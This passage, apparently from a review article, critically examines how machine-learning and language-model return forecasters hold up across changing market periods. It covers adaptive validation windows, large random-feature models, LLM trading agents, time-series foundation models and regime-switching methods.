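3. It compares two candidates by the average difference between their squared errors on validation days, choosing how many months to look back for that particular pair.
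4. It runs a tournament. One candidate, picked at random, meets all the others, and only those that beat it stay in. The procedure then picks another at random from the survivors, and continues until one candidate is left or none can beat the one picked.

The main idea is in the third step, where the procedure estimates two errors for each possible look-back. It estimates the error from limited data with a margin of error, which shrinks as the look-back grows. It estimates the error from stale data as the largest disagreement with any shorter look-back, after subtracting the margins of error of both look-backs. The procedure then uses the look-back with the smallest total.

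Suppose there are only two look-backs to choose from. Over the last 60 months, model B's squared error was lower than A's by 0.3, with a margin of 0.2. Over the last 6 months, A's was lower by 1.0, with a margin of 0.6. The two estimates differ by 1.3, which exceeds their combined margins by 0.5. The long look-back scores 0.7 (this excess plus its own margin) and the short one scores 0.6 (its margin alone). The lower score wins, so the procedure uses the last 6 months and picks A. If A had led by only 0.4 over those 6 months, the difference would have been within the combined margins, and the procedure would have used all 60 months and picked B. Because the procedure responds only to changes that are large relative to the noise, it can miss a slow decline in a premium.

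Comparing models in pairs reduces noise because a turbulent month raises both models' errors, and much of that increase cancels in the difference. The tournament remains manageable because the expected number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Capponi and colleagues prove that the winner does nearly as well as the best candidate in hindsight, apart from logarithmic factors and additional error from drift and limited validation data. The proof assumes that data from different periods are independent.

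### The test on industry portfolios

The candidates were random forests and three kinds of penalized linear regression, with 28 settings in all. Each was trained on the last 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 months, or on all the data available. The fixed-window benchmarks selected from the same candidates but always used the same length of validation history. Since every method could select its training window, the comparison measures the benefit of adapting that validation length. The table gives the out-of-sample R-squared against a forecast of zero.

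| Validation history | 1990–2016 | June–Oct 1990 | May–Oct 2001 | Nov 2007–June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

The adaptive procedure's score over the whole period was 14% above that of the best fixed window. In 2001 and 2007–2009 its lead was only 0.002. The clear win came in 1990, over just five months. Capponi and colleagues attribute it to the oil shock that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which had no precedent in their data. A simpler explanation may be that the procedure gained mainly by ignoring the crash of October 1987. The data began in September 1987, so in mid-1990 the 32-month rule differed from the full-history rule only by leaving out the first one to five months. From July 1990, those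 months included the crash, and leaving them out raised the score by 0.040.

The shortest fixed look-back did best in the 1990 recession, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in 2007–2009. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a long history can help in a crisis because recent data are so noisy, and because it may include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one more than the preceding calm does.

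The gain for investors depended on how they used the forecasts. A portfolio that weighed forecasts against risk had an average monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best fixed window. A simpler portfolio, which held equal amounts of each industry and sold short those with negative forecasts, had a ratio of 0.359, compared with 0.354. These figures assume a trading cost of only 0.04% divided by 252 per unit of turnover. At a full 0.04%, the first portfolio's turnover would cost about 0.48% a month. The fixed-window portfolios would lose at least as much because they traded more.

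The level of the scores deserves more suspicion than the ranking. An R-squared of 0.049 is very high for returns, and it may depend on when the predictors became known. There were 129 of them:

- 94 returns on portfolios that buy shares with a high value of some company characteristic and sell those with a low value
- 17 industry returns from the previous day
- 15 monthly series from an earlier machine-learning study, including portfolio returns and summaries of the economy
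- 3 standard factors, for the market, company size and value

The description of the data mentions a lag for the standard factors and the industry returns, but not for the monthly series, which it assigns to every trading day of the same month. If March's figures entered the model on March 1, the forecasts used information that investors did not yet have. Someone who knew a month's total return in advance and spread it evenly over 21 trading days would get an R-squared of about 1/21, or 0.048, on independent daily returns. The similarity to 0.049 may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to repeat the test with every monthly series lagged. All the methods used the same predictors, so a leak would inflate their scores more than it would distort the comparison between them.

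### The dispute over very large models

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024) that models with far more parameters than observations time the American market better the more parameters they have. The trade-off between drift and complexity seems to rule such models out. The method, which Coqueret and Laguerre describe and replicate, starts with 15 predictors (14 economic and financial indicators and the market's last return). It multiplies them by random weights and takes sines and cosines of the results to produce hundreds or thousands of features. A ridge regression then fits these features to only 12 months of returns, and its forecast sets the size of the position in the market.

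Infinitely many sets of 600 coefficients fit 12 returns exactly, and the ridge penalty favours sets with small coefficients. Supporters of large models argue that complexity itself shrinks coefficients in a similar way, so the benefit of approximating the true relation more closely outweighs the extra noise.

Nagel objects that the method is much simpler than it looks. With many features, it becomes a kernel regression, in which the similarity between two months with predictors $G$ and $G'$ is

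$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\lVert G-G'\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is now a setting known as the bandwidth. The forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns, and similar months tend to get more weight. Economic indicators move slowly, so the most similar months are usually the latest ones, and the strategy buys after the market has risen. When the predictors fluctuate more, every past month looks less similar and the position shrinks. In Nagel's account, the strategy therefore amounts to trend-following that adjusts for volatility. If that is right, its success says little about whether large models can discover complex relations.

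Buncic, and separately Guo and colleagues, found that adding a constant to the predictors reverses the original study's result, so that performance falls as complexity rises. Small models then have much higher Sharpe ratios than the large ones in the original study. A plausible reason is that a model without a constant cannot directly forecast a steady positive premium, and extra features partly make up for this. Berk objects that the original approach lacks a basis in financial theory. Cartea and colleagues argue that extra predictors add more noise than the original study allowed for.

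In a 2025 paper that Capponi and colleagues quote, Kelly and Malamud now accept that financial data are probably non-stationary and call for research on models that can withstand structural breaks. This does not answer the objections about trend-following and the missing constant.

The uneven returns mentioned earlier, about 0.5% a month in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019, come from Coqueret and Laguerre's replication of this method with 600 features and the original bandwidth of 2. The strategy was very risky. Its best Sharpe ratio over the full sample was about 0.3 a year, so an average return of 3% a month implies a volatility of about 120% a year. Holding the market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 over 1926–2020. At a volatility of 16% a year, these ratios correspond to annual excess returns of about 5% for the strategy and 7% for the market.

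An investor also has to choose the bandwidth in advance. The table compares monthly returns using the bandwidth that worked best in the previous 15 years with returns using the one that turns out to work best in the coming period. For 1930–1944, which has no previous period, the first column shows the average over all bandwidths.

| Period | Previous period's best bandwidth | Best bandwidth in hindsight |
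|---|---|---|
| 1930–1944 | 5.08% | 25.16% |
| 1945–1959 | 23.45% | 28.90% |
| 1960–1974 | −6.78% | 6.73% |
| 1975–1989 | 0.84% | 0.84% |
| 1990–2004 | 4.37% | 4.98% |
| 2005–2019 | 12.11% | 12.11% |

The setting that had previously performed best worked well in the last three periods, but in 1960–1974 it produced a large loss when a gain was possible. With a much stronger ridge penalty, a regression on the 15 original predictors earned 6.40% a month over the full sample, compared with 5.75% for the 600-feature model.

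Coqueret and Laguerre attribute the uneven results to changing coefficients. They estimate the coefficients over rolling 15-year windows and find several breaks, the clearest in December 1982. But neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so the estimates move in long waves even when the true coefficients are constant, and a search for breaks will tend to find some. Coqueret and Laguerre also simulate returns without drift, on which the strategy earns much more, but these returns contain no random noise, which makes them far easier to forecast than real ones. The uneven performance is well established, but how much of it comes from drift remains uncertain.

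Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, finds that whether a random-feature model beats a forecast of zero depends on the ridge penalty and on how strong the signal is relative to the noise. Below a certain penalty, the model does worse than the zero forecast however strong the signal is. Drift raises the signal strength the model needs to beat that forecast.

A case with one predictor shows why. Let the true coefficient be $b$ in training and $cb$ afterwards, let the estimate of $b$ have a variance of $v$, and let the forecaster multiply the estimate by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1. If the predictor has mean zero and unit variance, the forecast beats zero on average only if

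$$s < \frac{2c\,b^2}{b^2+v}$$

If $v$ equals $b^2$, any $s$ below 1 is good enough when nothing changes, but $s$ has to be below 0.5 if the coefficient halves. Laguerre proposes estimating the signal in past returns and then choosing the smallest penalty that would still protect the forecast if the signal weakened by a given amount. Adding features does not provide this protection, because when the signal weakens after training, the damage relative to a stable market grows with the number of features. Earlier work, by contrast, had found that large models keep some of their advantages under covariate shift.

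If the coefficient changes sign, $c$ is negative and no positive $s$ satisfies the condition, so the forecaster would have done better to predict zero.

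## Tests of machine-learning and language-model traders across market periods

A trader that has learned to favour risky shares should match or beat a rising market and lose more than a falling one. A trader whose forecasts have merely lost their value should do poorly in both. Testing the same trader in several market periods can therefore help distinguish a reversed risk-return relation from a weak one. Most tests of the newest traders, which use language models, have been too short for this.

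### Language-model agents outside their original tests

A language-model trading agent uses a large language model to choose whether to buy, sell or hold a share, based on the share's latest prices, news and company filings. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the tests that the developers of such agents had published. One agent had traded three shares for three months, and another, FinMem, had traded five shares for six months.

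Li and colleagues reran FinMem on four stocks over its original test period, October 6, 2022 to April 10, 2023, using two OpenAI language models. The table gives total returns.

| Share | Buy and hold | FinMem, as published | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% |
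| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% |

Much of the advantage disappeared before the market could have changed. Some difference between runs is expected, because the original studies left out details such as trading costs and language models can produce different outputs from the same prompt. With GPT-4o-mini, FinMem beat buy-and-hold on the two shares that fell and trailed it on the two that rose. A second agent, FinAgent, did the same. An agent that kept much of its money in cash would produce this pattern without any skill, although cash alone cannot explain the gains on Tesla.

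Li and colleagues also report that FinMem's published 23% gain on Microsoft became a 22% loss in a test two months longer, while the share itself rose by 33%. The loss comes from a separate run in a paper about another agent, FinCon, so the new run may account for as much of the change as the extra months.

In an extended test covering 2004–2024, FinMem's Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 0.64, almost the same as the 0.63 from holding the share. On Netflix it was 0.29, against 0.62 from holding. But these four companies are famous partly because their shares did so well, which makes any strategy that buys them look better. The main test therefore uses companies that were in the S&P 500 at the start of each year, including those that later left the stock exchange. It chooses shares in four ways: at random, by recent gains, by low volatility, and by FinCon's own selection method. Each method picked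 between 63 and 91 different companies over the whole test. Each trader handles every share separately for a year, and can either own it or hold cash.

On the randomly chosen shares, buy-and-hold returned 6.7% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. FinAgent returned 4.5% with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1% with a ratio of −0.25. ARIMA, a decades-old statistical method that forecasts prices from recent prices, returned 6.9% with a ratio of 0.26. Li and colleagues also estimated the agents' alphas on recent winners and on low-volatility shares, and none was distinguishable from zero.

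The Sharpe ratios appear to be averages of ratios calculated separately for each share and year, so a year in which an agent hardly trades can bring the average down sharply. Cash earns nothing in the simulation, but the calculation subtracts a risk-free return of 3%, so an agent that makes 1% with a volatility of 2% gets a ratio of −1. On recent winners, FinAgent returned 14.0% a year and buy-and-hold 9.9%, but their average ratios were 0.10 and 0.38. Dividing each strategy's average excess return by its average volatility instead reverses this ranking, giving roughly 0.36 for FinAgent and 0.18 for buy-and-hold. On the random shares, buy-and-hold has the higher ratio by either calculation.

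### Rising and falling years

Li and colleagues also split the results by market state. They call a year rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, falling if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. The table gives average Sharpe ratios, with one calculated row added for comparison.

| Strategy | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| Holding on a random half of days (calculated) | 0.43 | −0.20 |
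| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

An investor who owns a share on a random half of days gets about half its excess return and about 71% of its volatility, and so about 71% of its Sharpe ratio. Both agents did worse than that in both kinds of year. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious when the market rewards risk and too aggressive when it punishes risk. Poor timing throughout, together with trading costs and the penalty for idle cash, would explain the figures just as well. A trader that had learned in good years to favour risk would have had a ratio near 0.61 in rising years, and neither agent came close. (The paper's text credits FinAgent with halving buy-and-hold's shortfall in falling years, but its own figures put FinAgent slightly behind.)

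The falling-year column probably describes a single year, 2008. The S&P 500's loss of 18.1% in 2022 was too small to count as a fall, so that year is classed as sideways, as is every year in which the index gained less than 20%. Including those gains gives buy-and-hold a respectable Sharpe ratio of 0.48 in sideways years. For a single share, a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. Averaging over perhaps 15 shares reduces the error only a little, since most shares fell together in 2008. The gap of 0.10 between FinAgent and buy-and-hold is therefore too small to interpret. FinMem's gap of 0.69 is more suggestive, but it still comes from one crisis. In the paper's most striking example, FinMem's trading in Deere, the farm-machinery maker, lost almost 75% from its peak while the index lost about 50%. Holding Deere would have been a fairer comparison, because single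 shares often fall further than the index.

These agents also differ from the regression that learned a steep risk-return slope in a rising market, because nobody fitted GPT-4o-mini to a single period of returns. Its training text probably included many accounts of the 2008 crisis, which should have helped it. Li and colleagues also ran FinAgent with its trader preference set to "aggressive", so some of its risk-taking may come from that instruction, which a user could easily change.

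The reinforcement-learning traders in the same test are more like the regression, because they learned by trial and error on up to two years of earlier prices. On the random shares, the best of them had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18, between those of FinAgent and buy-and-hold. Too much caution hurt these traders' performance more than too much risk did. Another of them had only a quarter of buy-and-hold's volatility, so it must have held few shares most of the time.

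The agents' results may also reflect the language models they used. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model when OpenAI released it in 2024, and current models are far more capable. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reliably trade better, but they compared GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini only in the six-month test, where GPT-4o earned more in two of eight comparisons. A new backtest with a current model would be hard to interpret because the model's training data may cover the test years. Live trading avoids this problem but takes years to cover both a rising and a falling market.

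### Recessions in the training data

A model that fails because it was trained only on good years should do better if its training data also includes a bad one. Quantpedia's *Impact of Business Cycles on Machine Learning Predictions* summarizes a test of this idea by Wang, Fu and Fan, who used neural networks to forecast the S&P 500. They divided the index's history into seven overlapping stretches, each spanning two neighbouring recessions. They trained each network on data that included or excluded a recession, chose its settings on a validation period, and tested it on later data from the same stretch.

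Forecast errors were larger in five of the seven recessions than in expansions. Higher volatility could explain this without any change in the relation between predictors and returns, because when volatility doubles, the squared errors of even a perfect forecast of expected returns quadruple. Wang, Fu and Fan also link the errors to volatility, and note that the recessions in which the networks did well were unusually calm. The out-of-sample R-squared largely avoids this problem, and by that measure the adaptive method of Capponi and colleagues did better in the 2001 recession than over its whole test.

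Including a recession in the training data improved 22 of the 42 models. If the recession data made no difference and each result were a coin toss, 22 or more would improve about 44% of the time. Other additions did little better:

- Recent price changes, and changes in those changes, helped 24 of the 42 models.
- The risk-free rate helped 17.
- Economic indicators helped seven of nine models that had trained only on expansions, and four of nine that had also trained on a recession.

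Seven out of nine is the most encouraging result, but coin tosses would do at least as well about 9% of the time, and testing several additions made it more likely that one would do this well by chance.

A likely reason for the disappointing result is that each network was trained on at most one recession before the one it forecast. A recession may contribute hundreds of daily returns, but it is only one example of how recessions unfold, and a network trained on an oil shock may learn little that applies to a banking crisis. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on many recessions, which would require many more years of data.

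### Foundation models for time series

Another way to broaden a model's training is to use series unrelated to shares. Time series foundation models learn from large, varied collections of data, and their developers intend them to forecast new series with little or no further training. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* tests several of these models, mainly Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, on daily share returns from 94 countries over 34 years. It compares them with simpler methods such as CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.

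The main test covers American shares from 2001 to 2023. At the end of each year, the researchers refitted every model except those they used as released. Each day, a simulated portfolio bought the 10% of shares with the highest next-day forecasts and sold short the 10% with the lowest. The table gives Sharpe ratios before trading costs for models given each share's last 5 or 512 daily returns.

| Model | 5 days | 512 days |
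|---|---|---|
| Chronos, as released | −3.99 | 2.92 |
| Chronos, trained further on share returns | −0.80 | −0.32 |
| A smaller Chronos, trained only on share returns | −0.07 | 5.42 |
| CatBoost | 5.70 | 6.39 |

The ratio of −3.99 is a real reversal, since random rankings would give a ratio near zero before costs. Chronos lost 31% a year with great regularity, so its rankings contained information but were reversed. According to the paper, the model predicts that recent movements will continue, while daily share returns tend to reverse. The mismatch was between Chronos's training data and the share market, not between one market period and the next. An investor could have profited by taking the opposite positions, but only by knowing beforehand that the rankings were reversed.

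No comparable reversal appears when the market itself changes. Many of the models with long input histories stayed profitable before costs in both the recession of the early 2000s and the financial crisis. Nearly all the models, including CatBoost, weakened towards the end of the test. The researchers refitted CatBoost and the finance-trained models every year, so outdated training data cannot fully explain the decline. It fits better with McLean and Pontiff's finding that investors erode published patterns by trading on them.

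More varied data helped some models and hurt others. Adding foreign shares to the training data lowered CatBoost's Sharpe ratio from 6.39 to 4.67 but raised the small Chronos's from 5.42 to 6.04. A small TimesFM's ratio rose from 3.61 with American data alone to 7.62 with foreign returns and company characteristics. It reached 7.07 when artificial series generated by random formulas replaced the characteristics. These series contain no market history, so any benefit from them cannot have come from learning about past crises.

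Ratios this high depend heavily on small companies and on ignoring trading costs. Among the smallest quarter of companies, CatBoost's portfolio earned 126% a year before costs, compared with 1.4% among the largest quarter. A charge of 0.2% a day on the whole portfolio comes to about 50% a year, more than the 47% CatBoost earned across all companies. That charge is harsh because it also applies to shares held from one day to the next. With lower charges for large companies and slightly higher ones for small companies, CatBoost's ratio was 0.16, and the best of the main models reached 0.71.

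### A chart model fitted before 2001

The best evidence that a fitted model can keep working in later market periods comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Price Charts Rhyme*. They took an image-recognition model trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on charts from 1993–1999, each showing 20 days of prices and trading volume for one American share. In this second stage, the model learned to treat two charts as similar if similar returns had followed them. They chose the final version using data from 2000 and did not change it after that.

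The model forecasts a share's return by finding the 1,000 past charts in its library that are most similar to the share's chart and averaging the returns over the five days after each. Every week, a simulated portfolio buys the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest. From 2001 to 2025, the portfolio earned 85% a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.37.

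| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|
| 2001–2009 | 8.49 |
| 2010–2017 | 7.91 |
| 2018–2025 | 4.41 |

If weekly returns were independent and roughly normal, the fall from 8.49 to 4.41 would be about seven standard errors, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain it. The model's age explains some of the weakness in later years. A version that Chen and colleagues trained on 1993–2007 had a ratio of 6.79 over 2010–2025, compared with 5.51 for the original.

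Only part of the system stayed frozen, however. The library of charts kept growing, so a forecast for 2025 could draw on cases from 2024. Old cases were still useful for this pattern. Limiting the search to the last eight years lowered the ratio over the whole test from 6.37 to 5.77, and halving a chart's weight for every year of its age lowered it to 4.61.

The pattern probably lasted because it has little to do with the reward for market risk. The model mostly buys shares that have just fallen under heavy selling, and part of the fall then reverses. In the week before purchase, the shares it bought lost 5.4% relative to the ones it sold short, and they gained 2.6% over the next 20 trading days. Hurried sellers accept low prices in both good and bad markets. Of the 85% yearly return, 81 percentage points remained after Chen and colleagues removed the effects of the market and six other standard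 sources of return.

It is less certain that investors could have collected much of this return. Chen and colleagues charged 0.1% of each trade's value for the largest companies and 0.2% for the rest, which reduced the yearly return from 85% to 55%. That portfolio holds equal amounts of every share, however small the company. When they weighted shares by company size, with a cap for the largest, the return fell from 28% before costs to about zero after them. Excluding shares priced below $5 left 36% before costs. If trading costs again took about 30 percentage points, only about 6% a year would remain, and the investor would still have to pay to borrow the shares sold short. From 2008 onwards, the fifth of shares with the highest forecasts outperformed the fifth with the lowest by 14% a year among the shares that were easiest to trade and by 119% among the hardest.

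### Reversals and weakening

Checking whether the opposite trades would have made money before costs is a simple way to distinguish the two kinds of failure. Opposite trades would have made money for Chronos with five days of history, so its forecasts had the wrong sign. They would have lost heavily for the chart model in all three periods, including the weakest, so its forecasts kept the right sign. The sensible response to the chart model's decline is to trade less, or to stop once the expected gain no longer covers the costs.

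It is harder to tell whether FinMem and FinAgent failed because a relation they had learned reversed. Their Sharpe ratios were negative in falling years, but so was the ratio from simply holding the shares, so the negative ratios do not show such a reversal. Their weak results in rising years suggest that they had little skill to begin with.

The clearest candidates for a reversal between market periods are the traders that learned in one rising market to prefer holding shares. One such system, trained on data from 2012–2021, stayed invested in 2022, when betting against the market would have made money, although a single bad year can also be due to chance.

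## Forecasting return distributions conditional on the current market

A conditional forecast describes the returns that tend to follow conditions like today's, instead of averaging over all of history. Investors can use it to favour high-beta shares in calm markets and avoid them in turbulent ones, provided the history includes both. Ideally, the forecast covers the whole distribution of returns, because the chance of a large loss can change far more than the average return.

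### Regime-switching models

Regime-switching models, such as Cotter and Salvador's, give each hidden market state its own distribution of returns. In *Explainable Regime-Aware Investing*, Boukardagha (2026) credits Hamilton (1989) with introducing these models and Ang and Bekaert (2002, 2004) with showing that investors could gain by adjusting international portfolios to the regime.

Suppose there are two states. The risk-return slope is +12% a year in calm months and −20% in turbulent ones. If the probability of turbulence next month is $p$, the expected slope is

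$$12(1-p) - 20p = 12 - 32p$$

which is negative once $p$ exceeds 37.5%. Suppose also that the market has a 10% chance of leaving the calm state each month, and an 80% chance of staying in the turbulent one. Someone who knew the current state would forecast a slope of +8.8% after a calm month and −13.6% after a turbulent one.

With these probabilities, the market is turbulent a third of the time and the average slope over a long history is only +1.3%. Using the two conditional forecasts instead of that average would cut the mean squared error of the slope forecast by 49%.

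Nobody observes the state, however. Forecasters estimate its probability from the returns so far, which they call filtering. Let $p$ be the probability of turbulence before this month's return $r$ arrives, and let $f_T(r)$ and $f_C(r)$ be the probability densities of that return in the turbulent and calm states. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability

$$q = \frac{p\,f_T(r)}{p\,f_T(r) + (1-p)\,f_C(r)}$$

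and the probability of turbulence next month is $0.8q + 0.1(1-q)$.

The delay in this process can cause large losses. Suppose the market's monthly excess return averages 1% with a standard deviation of 3% in the calm state, and −1.7% with a standard deviation of 6% in the turbulent state. A forecaster is sure that last month was calm, but the market then turns turbulent and falls 5% in each of the next two months. The investor sizes the position by the earlier mean-variance rule with a risk aversion of 3, and can borrow but not sell short.

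| Month | Probability of turbulence beforehand | Forecast slope | Share of capital in the market | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | +8.8% | 198% | 9.9% |
| Second | 28% | +3.0% | 46% | 2.3% |
| Third | 49% | −3.6% | 0% | none |

By the time the forecast slope turns negative, the investor has lost about 12%, more than someone who simply held the market. An investor relying on the long-run average would have had only 19% of their capital in the market and lost about 2%. The investor using the conditional forecast lost more at the switch because the forecast was so optimistic while the market was calm, but earned about ten times as much during the calm months as the investor using the long-run forecast.

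Turbulence takes even longer to detect when it starts with small returns. If the market had returned −1.7% in the first turbulent month, the average for that state, the estimated probability that the month was turbulent would have fallen from 10% to 8%, because small returns are more typical of the calm state. A return of +8% would have raised it to 19%. The filter responds mainly to the size of market movements, so it detects high volatility much better than low expected returns.

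Forecasts of volatility are also more plausible than forecasts of the slope. If investors widely expected a slope of −13.6%, they would sell risky shares until prices were low enough to offer a positive return again. In the example, the chance of losing more than 10% in a month is 0.8% after a calm month and 6.6% after a turbulent one. That difference alone justifies holding less in turbulent markets, whatever the sign of the slope.

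### Reweighting past data to resemble the next month

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DDG-DA*, leave the forecasting model as it is and change the data it learns from. Their method learns from past changes in the market how to weight old observations so that they resemble the month to come:

1. It divides history into monthly tasks. Each task pairs two years of training data with the month that follows, so the first pairs 2009–2010 with January 2011.
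2. For each task, a weighting model takes as input how closely each part of the training data resembles other recent periods, and outputs a weight for every observation.
3. A linear regression fitted with those weights forecasts returns in the following month.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weighting model to reduce the errors of these forecasts across all tasks from 2011 to 2015.

From 2016 on, the weighting model stays fixed, and its weights go into the monthly retraining of whatever forecasting model the investor prefers. The linear regression in the third step is only a stand-in used for learning the weights. Its coefficients have an exact formula,

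$$\hat\phi = (X'QX)^{-1}X'Qy$$

where $X$ holds the predictors, $y$ the returns and $Q$ the weights. The formula makes it possible to calculate how a small change in any weight would change next month's error, which gradient descent requires.

The stated aim is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between next month's data and the reweighted data. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, it equals

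$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Li and colleagues assume that returns are normal with constant variance and that the distribution of the predictors hardly changes. Minimizing the divergence then amounts to minimizing squared forecast errors. So despite its aim, the method adapts only to changes in the average return for given predictor values, not to changes in volatility.

In the two-state example, a two-year window might contain 18 calm months and six turbulent ones. With equal weights, a regression on beta would give a slope of +4%. Giving the turbulent months 80% of the total weight would produce −13.6%, the right forecast for a market that is already turbulent. But if the window contained only calm months, no weighting could produce a slope below +12%. Real markets can stay calm for more than two years, so a two-year window is short for this purpose.

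Li and colleagues tested the method on about 4,000 Chinese shares from 2016 to 2020. They simulated a portfolio of 50 shares with high forecasts and deducted trading costs. With LightGBM, a model based on decision trees, the portfolio beat the CSI 500 index by 25.7% a year, compared with 17.5% when all observations had equal weight and 18.5% when weights declined exponentially with age. Its largest drawdown relative to the index was 13.8%, less than half that of either alternative.

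It is fair to feature LightGBM because it did best on the validation data, but it also benefited by far the most from DDG-DA. DDG-DA earned the highest return with all seven forecasting models in the study, but its median lead over exponential weights was only 1.3 percentage points a year. With three of the seven models, DDG-DA had a larger drawdown than exponential weights.

The method depends on market changes being gradual or recurring. At the start of the Chinese crash of early 2016, it gave more weight to earlier periods of falling prices. When Li and colleagues simulated data whose coefficients changed abruptly and at random, the method had no reliable advantage. It also assumes that markets will keep changing as they did in 2011–2015, a period that provided only about 60 monthly examples to learn from.

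### Fifteen years without retraining

DDG-DA seems to fail badly in a later study. Peng, Khushi and Poon (2026), in *CAST*, measured the errors of one-day-ahead price forecasts over five successive periods between 2010 and 2025. On a basket of 30 Japanese shares, the errors of DDG-DA and two neural networks grew to 8 to 20 times their initial size.

However, the models were almost certainly not retrained. Every method was fitted only to data from 2005–2010, and Peng and colleagues state that none had access to the test period during training. DDG-DA is designed to guide monthly retraining, so it could not work as intended in this setup. The result is a warning about using any fitted model for 15 years without an update, and has little bearing on whether reweighting works.

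The measure of error may exaggerate even that warning, because it is based on price levels instead of returns. If a share traded near 1,000 yen in the training data and later rose to 4,000, a network that could not forecast prices above 1,000 would be wrong by 75%. That is 15 times an initial error of 5%, even if the relation between predictors and returns had not changed. A forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's would be wrong only by one day's movement in both 2010 and 2025, so it would look robust by this measure despite being useless to an investor.

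Peng and colleagues propose a system called CAST, whose errors stayed close to their initial size in all four markets they tested. CAST starts each forecast from the latest prices and combines flat, straight and curved projections, giving more weight to those that have recently been accurate. Its fixed parameters also date from before 2010, but its estimate of the current price does not, so one would expect stable errors whether or not it has forecasting skill. Over the 15 years, its simulated portfolios turned $1,000 into between $1,133 and $1,633 before trading costs, a return of at most 3.3% a year. Their largest drawdowns were between 3% and 16%.

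### Analogues, scenarios and quantile targets

Newer methods differ in how they describe the current market and in what they produce from it. The simplest approach is to look for similar moments in the past. Vercellino's (2026) CRAFT (*Conditional Regime Analog Forecasting with Trajectories*) sorts the return paths leading up to each past date into recurring types, and does the same for the paths that followed. It then estimates which types of earlier path tend to lead to which types of later path. The forecast is a sample of the paths that followed past dates, weighted by these estimates and by how closely the path before each date resembles the latest one. Each draw contains the returns of all assets together, so the sample preserves their tendency to fall at the same time, but it cannot contain a kind of crisis that is absent from the data.

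Alzahrani (2025), in *Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions*, generates new scenarios instead. A regime-switching model first estimates the current state of ten exchange-traded funds. A diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, then generates possible returns for that state. It is trained with extra weight on bad outcomes. Finally, the method chooses a portfolio by trading off the forecast return against the variance and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios.

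Boukardagha applies regimes to American shares, bonds, gold, oil and the dollar. The method averages each regime's expected returns and covariances, weighted by the regime's current probability, and passes the results to a mean-variance optimizer. One difficulty is that daily re-estimation can swap the labels of the states, so that the state numbered 1 yesterday becomes number 2 today. Boukardagha therefore matches each new state to the nearest earlier one by the Wasserstein distance, which for a single asset with normal returns is

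$$\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$$

A new state with a mean of −1.5% and a standard deviation of 6.5% is 0.5 away from the earlier example's turbulent state and 4.3 away from its calm one, so it gets the turbulent label.

Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek (2026), in *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution*, skip the separate forecast. They use reinforcement learning to choose the weights of 11 portfolios, such as the market, momentum and several industries, given market conditions and current holdings. The goal is to maximize a chosen quantile of future payoffs:

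$$V(s) = \max_w\, Q_\tau\!\left[\,r(w,s) + \delta V(s') \mid s\,\right]$$

Here $s$ describes the market and the current holdings, $w$ is the new set of weights, $r$ is the next payoff, $s'$ is the next state and $\delta$ is the discount factor. $Q_\tau$ is the value below which the payoff falls with probability $\tau$. A cautious investor sets $\tau$ at 0.1 to improve the bad outcomes, and an ambitious one sets it at 0.9 to improve the good ones.

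| Method | Test period | Market conditions covered | Result against a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical analogues | 18 forecast dates in simulated data | Three simulated regimes | Error score 4% worse than sampling from all history |
| Simulated scenarios | 2020–2025 | Three estimated regimes, including the 2020 and 2022 falls | Sharpe ratio 1.23, against 1.02 |
| Regime-weighted averages | 680 trading days, including spring 2025 | Five estimated regimes, one of them for only 14 days | Sharpe ratio 2.18, against 1.59 |
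| Quantile target, $\tau$ = 0.1 | Early 2000s to at least 2022, in two-year blocks | Four crises, from the dot-com bust to 2022 | Sharpe ratio 0.94, against 0.87 |

The largest gain, a lead of 0.59 in Sharpe ratio, comes from the shortest market test, which covers 680 days. If the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.5, so the lead could easily be luck. The regime in which shares did badly lasted only 14 days, far too short to show that the method handles such markets well.

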